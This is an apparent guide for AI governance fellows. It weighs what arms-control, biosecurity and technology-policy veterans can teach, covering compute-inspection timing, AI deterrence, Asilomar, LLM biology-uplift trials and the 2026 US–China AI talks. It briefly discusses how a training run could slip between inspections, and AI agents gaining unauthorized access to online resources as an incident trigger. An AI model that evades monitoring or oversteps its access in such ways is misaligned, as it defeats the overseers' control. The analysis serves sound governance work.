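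An IAEA for AI would have to inspect the United States and China first, and the IAEA model fits them poorly. The NPT obliges only states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. If an inspector reports a serious breach, the matter can go to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. New START is a better precedent, since each party inspected the other and could withdraw if dissatisfied.

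After Hiroshima, no government doubted what a nuclear weapon could do. AI has produced no comparable event, and experts still disagree about how great its risks are. Even a shared fear of nuclear weapons was not enough to produce an agreement at first. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

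*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review by a political scientist at Uppsala University, collects scholars' conclusions about this failure. In one of the studies it covers, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They attribute the relative success of the NPT to the fact that by then each superpower could devastate the other, and both preferred that no more countries get the bomb.

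Daley raises a related doubt about AI. A leading state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to accept monitoring that would warn its rival, while one that expects the lead to keep changing hands has more. Veterans of US–Soviet arms control mostly worked in the second situation, after the two sides reached rough parity, and may assume that both sides want a deal.

Nuclear technology moved very fast at first. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in 1945. The agreements came later, with the NPT following 23 years after the first test, when governments already understood what they were limiting. The IAEA still assumes that one weapon requires about 8 kilograms of plutonium. Critics think the true figure is much lower, but the amount needed doesn't fall every year.

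The amount of computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of ability keeps falling. If it halves every year, a limit set today at some number of operations would, in three years, permit models as capable as those that need eight times as many today. Some systems also improve by using more computation when they answer a question, without a new training run. Daley therefore considers training compute defensible to monitor in the near term but not permanently. New START lasted ten years and was then extended for five. A mentor used to such terms might advise a fellow to get the number right and keep it fixed, but an AI limit needs a revision date in its text.

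The premise about a physical input holds up best of the four, but only while a model is in training. A few states hold most of the chips, though companies control them. It is too early to tell how much fear the rivals share. The premise about pace is false as it stands, so an agreement would need frequent revision.

### A training run that takes 29 days

To judge the pace of inspections, suppose a data center has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is roughly what a developer could expect from Nvidia's H100, announced in 2022. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which a 2025 California law calls a model a frontier model, would take about 29 days.

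| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days |

The IAEA's shortest usual interval between inspections is one month. A developer could start a training run just after one monthly visit and finish it just before the next. Inspections every three months would easily miss such a run, though they would suit a site with only 10,000 chips.

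The IAEA also uses randomly timed inspections, which would help. If they came once every 30 days on average, there would be about a 38% chance that none fell during the run. For the most sensitive nuclear material, the IAEA wants at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion. A 90% chance of at least one visit during the run would require random visits every 12 or 13 days on average. Even then, an inspector who arrived on day 15 would need a way to tell what the chips were doing, because they look the same whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions.

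If the chips kept reliable records, inspectors could discover the training run later. Late discovery still has some value with nuclear material, because the missing plutonium still exists, takes time to make into a weapon, and can be taken back from its owner. A trained model may need some further work, but if someone has copied it to another country, inspectors have nothing left to count. Daley says that a system that detects the run only after the model has been copied "provides information, not a warning," and he recommends monitoring during training.

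Arms control also has a precedent for continuous on-site monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union stationed teams of 30 monitors at three missile assembly plants, where they lived nearby and continuously watched the gates for objects big enough to contain a missile. New START dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. A veteran who remembers it might suggest something similar for data centers, but the gates are the wrong place to watch because a model can be sent out over a network cable.

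### Whether the comparison helps when the fields differ

Hatz thinks comparisons with nuclear history can help even where AI is very different. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, using terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence." She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear field, then added others from their reference lists, 43 in total.

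She sorted them by the problem they addressed. Some study the early years of nuclear technology, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and tried to control it. Others deal with security and strategy between states, or with international institutions and agreements. The newest group concerns safety regulation within one country and draws more on nuclear power than on nuclear weapons. Its lessons include making developers show that risks stay below a set level, deciding in advance which incidents they must report, and settling who pays for a disaster. This distinction is useful to programs looking for mentors, because someone who regulated reactors and someone who negotiated warhead limits both count as nuclear experts but would teach quite different things.

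According to Hatz, scholars can use the nuclear case to find concepts for analyzing rivalry, learn what to avoid, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Scholars can learn even from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Her method probably favors this conclusion. She left out works that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or that made no recommendations, so her sample would miss many people who consider the comparison useless. The review also describes how scholars use the analogy, and officials may use it differently. The Vietnam decisions that Khong studied suggest that a comparison can settle officials' view of the stakes before anyone lists how the cases differ.

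Klyman and Piliero mainly object that no line separates peaceful from harmful AI. Under many nuclear agreements, a country can run reactors but promises not to make bomb-grade material, which they say has no peaceful purpose. But the same AI model may help a chemist design a drug and a terrorist make a toxin. They would rather limit what states do with AI than restrict the technology. One of their examples is the US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which regulated how warships behaved near one another without limiting the ships themselves. That agreement is also arms control in the broad sense, so they mostly object to the choice of precedent.

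AI Frontiers also argues that nuclear weapons and AI differ in strategic value, because even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas an old AI model is merely worse than a new one. It concludes that governments should look to bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. It concedes that superintelligence, if built, might bring a sudden and lasting advantage, so people who expect superintelligence soon will find this criticism less persuasive.

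Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, oppose any agreement. They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies while China's government would ignore it. They also call it a category error to apply limits and inspections to a general-purpose technology, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing this second argument, based on a conversation with one of them.

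Dodge and Hochberg say that the Soviet Union and Russia had an extremely poor record of compliance, while Baker reports that both superpowers are widely considered to have mostly complied with the treaties limiting their arsenals. They differ partly because Baker asks whether the monitors noticed violations, while Dodge and Hochberg ask whether anyone acted on them. For example, the victors of the First World War knew that Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty and did too little about it, so better inspections would not have helped.

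Dodge and Hochberg prefer to deny China chips and chipmaking tools. But that also depends on knowing where the chips are and who uses them, and they admit that current enforcement has gaps. If governments can't track chips well enough for a treaty, it is hard to see how they could track them well enough for a blockade, which has to work without China's help. Their warning about enforcement still stands, so a fellow who drafts an AI agreement should write down what each side would do the day after it caught the other cheating.

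### The instinct to reach for deterrence

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea to AI under the name "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," after mutual assured destruction, in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. A state that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the project, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by bombing data centers. That expectation could discourage states from trying.

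The proposal will probably sound more familiar to a veteran of nuclear strategy than it should. Nuclear deterrence discouraged governments from using weapons they already had, while the AI version would discourage them from building a dangerous system. A missile launch was unmistakable, and radar and satellites could trace it within minutes. With AI, rivals would have to decide which training run was the dangerous one, possibly in less than a month and from incomplete intelligence. If they decided wrongly, they would have attacked another country over an ordinary commercial product.

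Attacks on nuclear programs that haven't yet produced a bomb are a closer precedent. In June 2025 Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, while China and the United States both have them. If either threatened to bomb the other's data centers, the threat would carry risks that the strikes on Iran did not.

Supporters can answer that the threat exists whatever anyone proposes, because major powers can already sabotage one another's data centers, and that it is better for governments to discuss the danger and agree on what would provoke an attack. This is a fair point, but it supports talks and clear warnings more than it supports relying on the threat.

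Deterrence can also support the opposite policy. Hatz's review includes a proposal by Baum and colleagues in which states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked essential AI infrastructure, so that rival AI powers could coexist. A mentor who says "deterrence will handle it" could therefore mean using threats to protect data centers, as in this proposal, or using the danger of an attack on them to keep a rival from pulling ahead, as in the other.

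### The instinct to reach for secrecy

Someone who worked with nuclear secrets may also be too quick to assume that restricting information is the safe course. Before the war, Leo Szilard tried to persuade his fellow physicists not to publish their work on fission. Katja Grace, whose study Hatz reviews, found that he had at best limited or ambiguous success. During the war, Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its security. Toby Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, expecting secrecy to give them time, because rivals would learn the main ideas and stay close behind.

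Secrecy has drawbacks even when it works. In another study that Hatz covers, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that it can badly damage an organization's decisions and undermine the trust that cooperation requires. They count excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the Baruch Plan faded.

Still, security veterans are right to want strong protection for a model's weights, because a thief who copies them has the finished product. They may also be right to protect the details of how a model could help someone build a weapon. Their instinct goes wrong when it extends to methods for keeping AI under control, since each side benefits if the other uses them. Klyman and Piliero give the example of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because it did not want a Soviet weapon to go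 off by mistake.

Jeffrey Ding, whose study of such cases Hatz also reviews, adds that simple safety ideas are easier to share than complex ones. Sharing complex technology requires close technical cooperation, which can expose sensitive information, so the two sides need more trust. A fellow could use this distinction to sort the parts of a proposal for US–China cooperation. An official can pass on the idea "test models before release" in one meeting, but working out how to run the tests might take engineers from both countries months.

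### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign ministry described the plan as a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

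US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China AI talks. In November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Taiwan's 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the governments had set the next round for 27 November.

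The incident channel is close to what arms controllers know best. Klyman and Piliero had suggested adapting the notices that warships gave under the incidents-at-sea agreement into warnings about dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He said one likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. A fellow could draft that threshold with help from someone who has run a military hotline, and the invented state bill on incident reports would be a reasonable place to start.

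The talks will probably produce limited results. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship can support. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Trade officials lead the dialogue, and nothing announced so far would limit what either country builds or let inspectors into a data center.

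After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always have a part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions on its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi says more broadly that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the pledge, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

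An arms controller would want to know which actions count as "major" and what the human has to do. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is at least formally involved in the decision. An inspector would need to look inside the command systems that both militaries guard most closely to tell that approval from real judgment. The pledge therefore resembles the rules for warships more than New START, and each side will have to judge the other mostly by its behavior.

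## Biosecurity: what its veterans teach well and where they mislead

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent disease outbreaks that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and to limit the damage when an outbreak happens. In some ways it is closer to AI governance than arms control is. Only governments own warheads, which have no everyday use, but thousands of laboratories handle dangerous germs to develop vaccines and treatments. Anyone with a sample can grow more, and the scientists usually understand the work better than the officials who oversee it.

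### What biosecurity officials do

Much of the field's work is overseeing risky research. Before an experiment begins, a committee at the university or company reviews it and decides what precautions it needs. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued its first rules for genetic engineering in 1976. The rules graded laboratories from P1, with the fewest precautions, to P4, with the most.

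Governments also keep lists of dangerous germs and toxins. Congress ordered the American list after a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail in 1995. The rules at first covered only transfers, but Congress extended them to possession after someone sent anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001. Laboratories that hold anything on the list must now register and admit inspectors, and the government vets their staff.

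Some officials work with the companies that make DNA to order. These companies can check customers' identities and compare orders with the DNA of dangerous organisms. Scientists interviewed for *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* said the industry's screening body is largely voluntary and covers only about 80% of orders. Proposals from Harvard's Belfer Center would make screening universal and require companies to verify their customers.

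Other officials prepare for outbreaks. They watch for unusual illness, stock medicines, and rehearse who will decide what.

### Skills that hold up in AI governance

Biosecurity officials have had to judge whether scientists should publish dangerous findings. In 2011 two teams made a strain of bird flu spread more easily between mammals. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out the methods, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers, and both appeared in 2012. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the episode as a precedent for restricting publication. The episode also shows the risk of reviewing research late, because the experiments were over, and one team had described its results at a conference, before the board saw either paper. A biosecurity mentor might advise a fellow to decide who will see the results before testing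 a dangerous AI capability.

Researchers who study whether AI helps novices in biology now face the same decision. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, asked a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to assess the risks of publishing, and the board approved publication. The board was not wholly independent, because two of the trial's funders, one of them an association of AI companies, each had a representative on it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that its results could draw attention to what language models (AI systems that answer in text, such as ChatGPT) can do for people with little training. It defends publication by arguing that hiding the results would slow work on safeguards. Researchers have an interest in concluding that they should publish.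 A fellow can ask whether a public summary, with the details reserved for a few people, would have been just as useful to those working on safeguards.

This skill needs one adjustment for AI. Someone who reads a dangerous paper still has to do the work it describes, but a model does part of that work for anyone who downloads its weights. An official used to cutting a paragraph from a paper may therefore underestimate the risk of releasing a model's weights.

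Biosecurity veterans also know how to deal with scientists who resist oversight. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes one such conflict in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After Harvard planned a laboratory in 1976 for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, the city council halted such work for three months and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor. The board asked for more precautions than the NIH required. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to his provost that the city now forbade research he wanted to do, even though the NIH allowed it. When scientists protested that they had no organisms safe enough to meet the rules, the city's health commissioner thought this was a good reason to create some.

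A few years later Mark Ptashne, a Harvard biologist, wanted to open a company laboratory in neighboring Somerville and offered to swallow anything it made. The city refused him a permit. Biogen, another new company, told Cambridge that it would sterilize its waste before it reached the sewers, and accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees. The council approved the rules Biogen needed by eight votes to one. A fellow who advises an AI company could learn from both cases to offer officials commitments they can check, since they cannot verify safety from a scientist's confidence.

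Planning for rare disasters also carries over. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, by Luca Righetti, considers a scenario in which AI makes science undergraduates noticeably better at producing dangerous viruses. The annual chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. The experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar median estimates, and everyone was very uncertain.

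Many newcomers would either ignore a risk of 0.6% a year or treat it as an emergency. Someone who has run a vaccine stockpile is used to spending steadily to prepare for an event that probably won't happen during her career, and to defending the budget in quiet years. She also knows to ask whether evidence of an outbreak may come too late. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends that policymakers ask the same question about AI risks, and consider whether evidence is likely to arrive in time to change course.

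The most useful habit biosecurity veterans teach may be to ask which step stops a would-be attacker. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) stresses that knowledge is only one part of what an attack requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of would-be attackers could make a workable plan and 5% of those could do the laboratory work, so 4% could do both. An AI that gave everyone a perfect plan would raise that to only 5%, while one that doubled laboratory success would raise it to 8%.

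The same reasoning applies to other misuse of AI. A telephone fraud ring may have a good script but too few people to make the calls, and an AI that can talk removes that limit. A fellow who learned from a biosecurity mentor to look for the limiting step would see this even if she had read nothing about fraud.

### Asilomar as proof that scientists can restrain themselves

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment, according to *Trust in Science*. They feared that bacteria with new genes might cause disease. The following February about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume (Michigan Public, 2025). The NIH based its rules largely on that meeting.

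Luis Campos, a historian who helped organize Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary meeting, told its audience that people remember the original conference in three ways. In Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, he describes these as a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of science, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to avoid regulation. Those who cite Asilomar as a model for AI companies assume that the scientists really held back, that this kept people safe, and that AI developers are in a similar position.

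The scientists did pause their work for about seven months, but WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* quotes one participant, Alexander Capron, as saying that they were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work." *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of people. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of two scientists who had signed the letter asking for the pause.

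It is less clear that the restraint kept anyone safe. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) praises Asilomar because research continued for decades without a documented harm to public health. But according to *Scientific slop*, scientists abandoned most of the restrictions within ten years as competition grew. If the restrictions had been preventing accidents, dropping them should have led to some. More likely, most of the work was less dangerous than the scientists had feared. They were right to be cautious when they didn't know the risks, but the case can't show that people will hold back from something that is both dangerous and profitable.

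AI developers are in a different position from the biologists of 1975. According to Quartz, Paul Berg, who led the organizers, pointed out that most of his colleagues worked in public institutions and could speak freely, while most AI scientists work for companies. The NIH could also stop funding universities that broke its rules, but companies took no NIH money and did not have to follow those rules. Scheffler reports that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of recombinant DNA use.

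Competition weakened the rules even at universities. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used material the NIH had not yet certified. Yi found that they kept working with the results for about a month after discovering the breach, then destroyed them. Genentech, which one of the patent's inventors helped found, was then less than a year old. Frontier AI companies already sell what they build, so the temptation to break rules is stronger.

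Pausing was also simpler in 1974. A biologist who put off an experiment could be fairly sure that nothing would happen in her laboratory. If an AI company stops training new models, the ones it has already released keep working for customers, and some can take actions that nobody at the company chose. A promise by the company's scientists to pause wouldn't cover those actions. The precautions from Asilomar may be more useful for AI than the pause, because they combined sealed rooms with strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people. An AI developer could similarly isolate a system during tests and limit what it could do if it got out.

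Asilomar's most useful lesson for AI may come from what companies did later. Biogen's managers chose Cambridge over other cities around Boston, despite its stricter rules, because the debate there was settled and the neighboring cities might still ban the work. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own rules. Local officials could also hold a company to account. After a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink in 1982, the company's president had to answer city officials' questions and take samples from the sewers himself.

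Biogen needed to be near Harvard and MIT, which gave Cambridge some power over it. An AI company can serve customers in Cambridge from a data center in another state, so a city has much less power over it. A rule for AI would have to apply wherever people use the model.

A mentor who recommends "an Asilomar for AI" probably means that the leading scientists should meet and agree on limits. A fellow should ask who would enforce those limits on a company that withdrew. According to an essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished for the Asilomar anniversary, self-regulation protected scientists' freedom for a while but eventually caused distrust. Even an agreement that held might therefore not satisfy the public.

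### Lists of dangerous items

Officials who have worked for years with lists of controlled agents tend to ask early what the AI list would be. A list is attractive because it makes clear what people may not hold without permission. But it works well only under certain conditions, which AI models mostly do not meet.

| Condition | Dangerous agents | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is in a thing that officials can name | Mostly true | Rarely, since the same model does useful and harmful work |
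| The thing changes slowly | Mostly true | False, since companies replace models within months |
| Officials can find everyone who has it | True of registered laboratories | True of models that companies keep to themselves, false once they publish the weights |
| It does harm only through what people do with it | Mostly true, counting accidents | Less true as systems act on their own |

Even in biology, the conditions do not hold perfectly. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist who was authorized to work at an Army laboratory.

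AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, weaken list-based controls more than ordinary chatbots do. In *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum expects agents to coordinate several specialized biological tools for work ranging from planning experiments to running automated laboratory equipment. Each tool might be harmless enough to stay off any list, and the danger would come from the combination, so an official could license every listed item and still miss it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests asking whether a proposal treats humans, AI systems or the two together as the actor. Lists of biological agents rest on the assumption that the actor is a person who holds the item and decides what happens to it.

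Lists still make sense for physical goods. Someone who used AI to plan an attack might still need DNA from a supplier, and the supplier can screen the order without knowing which model the customer used. If AI governance researchers propose relying entirely on controls inside the model, a biosecurity veteran is right to ask about supplier screening.

She will also recognize the commercial problem. A DNA company that turns away a suspicious customer loses the sale, possibly to a rival outside the voluntary 80%. An AI company that refuses risky requests may lose users to one that doesn't. Careful companies in both industries therefore have a reason to want a law that binds everyone, so a fellow seeking support for a bill could start with them.

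### The Biological Weapons Convention as a warning

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons program, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), a Los Angeles Review of Books report from the Asilomar anniversary, calls the convention "largely toothless." Many veterans conclude that an AI treaty without verification would be worse than none, because honest states would comply while others cheated.

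This conclusion assumes that the Soviet Union got away with cheating because nobody could check, which is only partly right. After an outbreak of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the United States publicly suspected a weapons accident, and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Other governments could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. They had no way to settle the question and were unwilling to penalize the Soviet Union for a violation.

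The veterans' conclusion also assumes that inspections would have worked. A vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory, and neither needs giant buildings. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 to 2001, but the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biodefense. AI companies would surely object that inspections would expose secrets about their models, so the commercial part of the warning holds.

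Inspectors could count the chips in a large AI training run, whereas a dangerous quantity of a biological agent can fit in a small room. A mentor from biosecurity may therefore be too pessimistic about checking such runs. Her pessimism is more justified about what people do afterwards with a model that runs on ordinary computers.

The convention still has some value. It bans any agent that has no peaceful justification, so nobody needs to update a list when scientists discover something new. Most of its members appear to have complied, though nobody can prove it without inspections. An AI agreement could likewise prohibit a purpose, such as using AI to attack another country's power grid, whatever model a state used.

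The Biological Weapons Convention treats a violation as something a government decides to do. If AI systems act on their own, a government could break an agreement without knowing it, and accusing it might be the wrong response. Outbreak preparedness offers a better precedent. Under the International Health Regulations, a state must tell the World Health Organization within 24 hours once it judges that an outbreak may become an international emergency. Notification isn't an admission of guilt, because diseases spread without anyone intending it. Governments do delay these reports when they fear for their trade, but a mentor who worked on the regulations may still have more to offer AI diplomats than one who worked on the weapons convention.

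### Two studies of what language models add

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published the largest survey of expert opinion on whether language models could help someone cause an epidemic. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* covers 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters," people with a strong record of predicting world events. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates and 59% knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

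The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Over thirty years, 0.3% a year gives a chance of about 9%, and 1.5% a year gives about 36%.

The institute asked these questions between December 2024 and February 2025, according to a story carried by Wish Pittsburgh. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, more than five years earlier than they expected.

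The experts also thought safeguards would help a lot. When they imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk rose to 1.25%. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These are opinions about situations that have never occurred, so they are better evidence of what experts believe than of the risk itself.

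Hong and colleagues tested the survey's question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Seventy-six, chosen at random, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

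The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), though this could also be chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps.

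Anyone who stresses hands-on skill would have expected roughly the main result, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But some details fit that view poorly. Experts had expected growing cells to be hard to learn without a teacher, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. The models did worst at assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Those are errors of knowledge, which a better model could correct even if users' manual skill did not improve.

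The trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to finish. So few succeeded that they calculated the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the tasks were easier than real life in that respect. The participants were novices, the models date from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models. But Scale AI reports that novices with language models beat trained experts on several tests of biology problems that need no laboratory.

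The Forecasting Research Institute also asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before it released them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete the core tasks:

| Group | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
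| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who knew the laboratory best, were the least accurate, and the biosecurity experts fell between the other two groups. Part of the gap may be chance, since there were only 17 virologists. But virologists' students arrive with some training and can ask for help, so virologists may not know from experience how a complete beginner does alone.

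After they saw the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again, and their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. o3 had already passed the virology test before they first answered, and the earlier panel had said that this would raise the risk to 1.5%. The later panel did not seem to think the risk had become five times as high, although the two groups and their definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat. Passing the test therefore probably meant less than the experts had imagined.

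### What to ask a biosecurity mentor

The two studies help a fellow decide which of a biosecurity mentor's judgments to rely on. A mentor who has worked in or inspected laboratories has seen many experiments fail, usually within days and for reasons she could find out. These are fairly good conditions for trusting an expert's instinct, so the fellow should believe her when she explains why a plan that looks complete on paper tends to fail at the bench. The virologists' forecasts suggest she is less reliable on how many beginners would succeed, so the fellow should ask her for cases rather than percentages.

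She has no such practice at predicting what models can do. The experts in the 2025 survey were wrong by years about a test in their own subject, and a veteran who last worked in a laboratory in 2010 might not do better. Test scores can also mislead, since high scores on biology tests in 2025 did not lead to success in the laboratory.

Many questions involve both kinds of judgment. A mentor who says that AI can't help an attacker because laboratory work is hard is right about the work, but she assumes that the attacker has to do it himself. Agents that run laboratory equipment would weaken that assumption. She may know whether a commercial laboratory would accept an unusual order from an unknown customer, but someone who tests agents will know better whether an agent could place it.

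Some mentors state their limits in advance. Byron Cohen, an epidemiologist who worked in the White House pandemic office and advised a Pentagon research agency, mentors for MATS on AI and biosecurity. He offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy and policy, and tells applicants that he isn't a machine-learning engineer and won't debug their code. Righetti and the biologist Seth Donoughe lead another MATS stream, for which they want people with a skeptical mindset to work out how someone might misuse AI in biology.

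A fellow in either stream could list the steps in an imagined misuse of AI, in general terms only, and ask the mentor which step would stop most people and how he knows. She could then ask someone who tests current models whether that step is still hard with a model's help.

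## Technology policy: what its veterans teach well and where they mislead

Technology policy is the work of making and applying rules for industries such as the internet, telecommunications and computer chips. Its veterans include congressional staff who drafted privacy bills, regulators who handled self-driving cars, officials who licensed chip exports, and company staff who lobbied all of them. Their work is closer to AI governance than a missile inspector's or a virologist's, and many have dealt with companies that now develop AI.

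Technology policy veterans' experience helps them learn about AI quickly, but it can also make them overconfident. A former internet regulator may feel, partly correctly, that she has seen it all before, while a missile inspector knows that a language model is outside her experience.

Veterans of company policy teams may also have a conflict of interest. Samuel Hammond of FAI told Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts, but that their view of the rules on chip sales is "prejudiced by their revenue strategy." A mentor who used to work for such a company may still own its shares, so a fellow should ask about this. The mentor may also be the only person the fellow meets who has seen what a company does in the week after a law passes.

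### What a veteran would notice in the Illinois law

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to regulate large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. From 2028 they must also undergo a yearly audit by an independent firm, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

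Drafting experience shows in a bill's deadlines. The invented state bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has the same limit but shortens it to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* traces much of the law's structure, including the audits and the duty to report, to privacy law. Anyone who worked on data-breach laws has already argued about when such a deadline starts to run.

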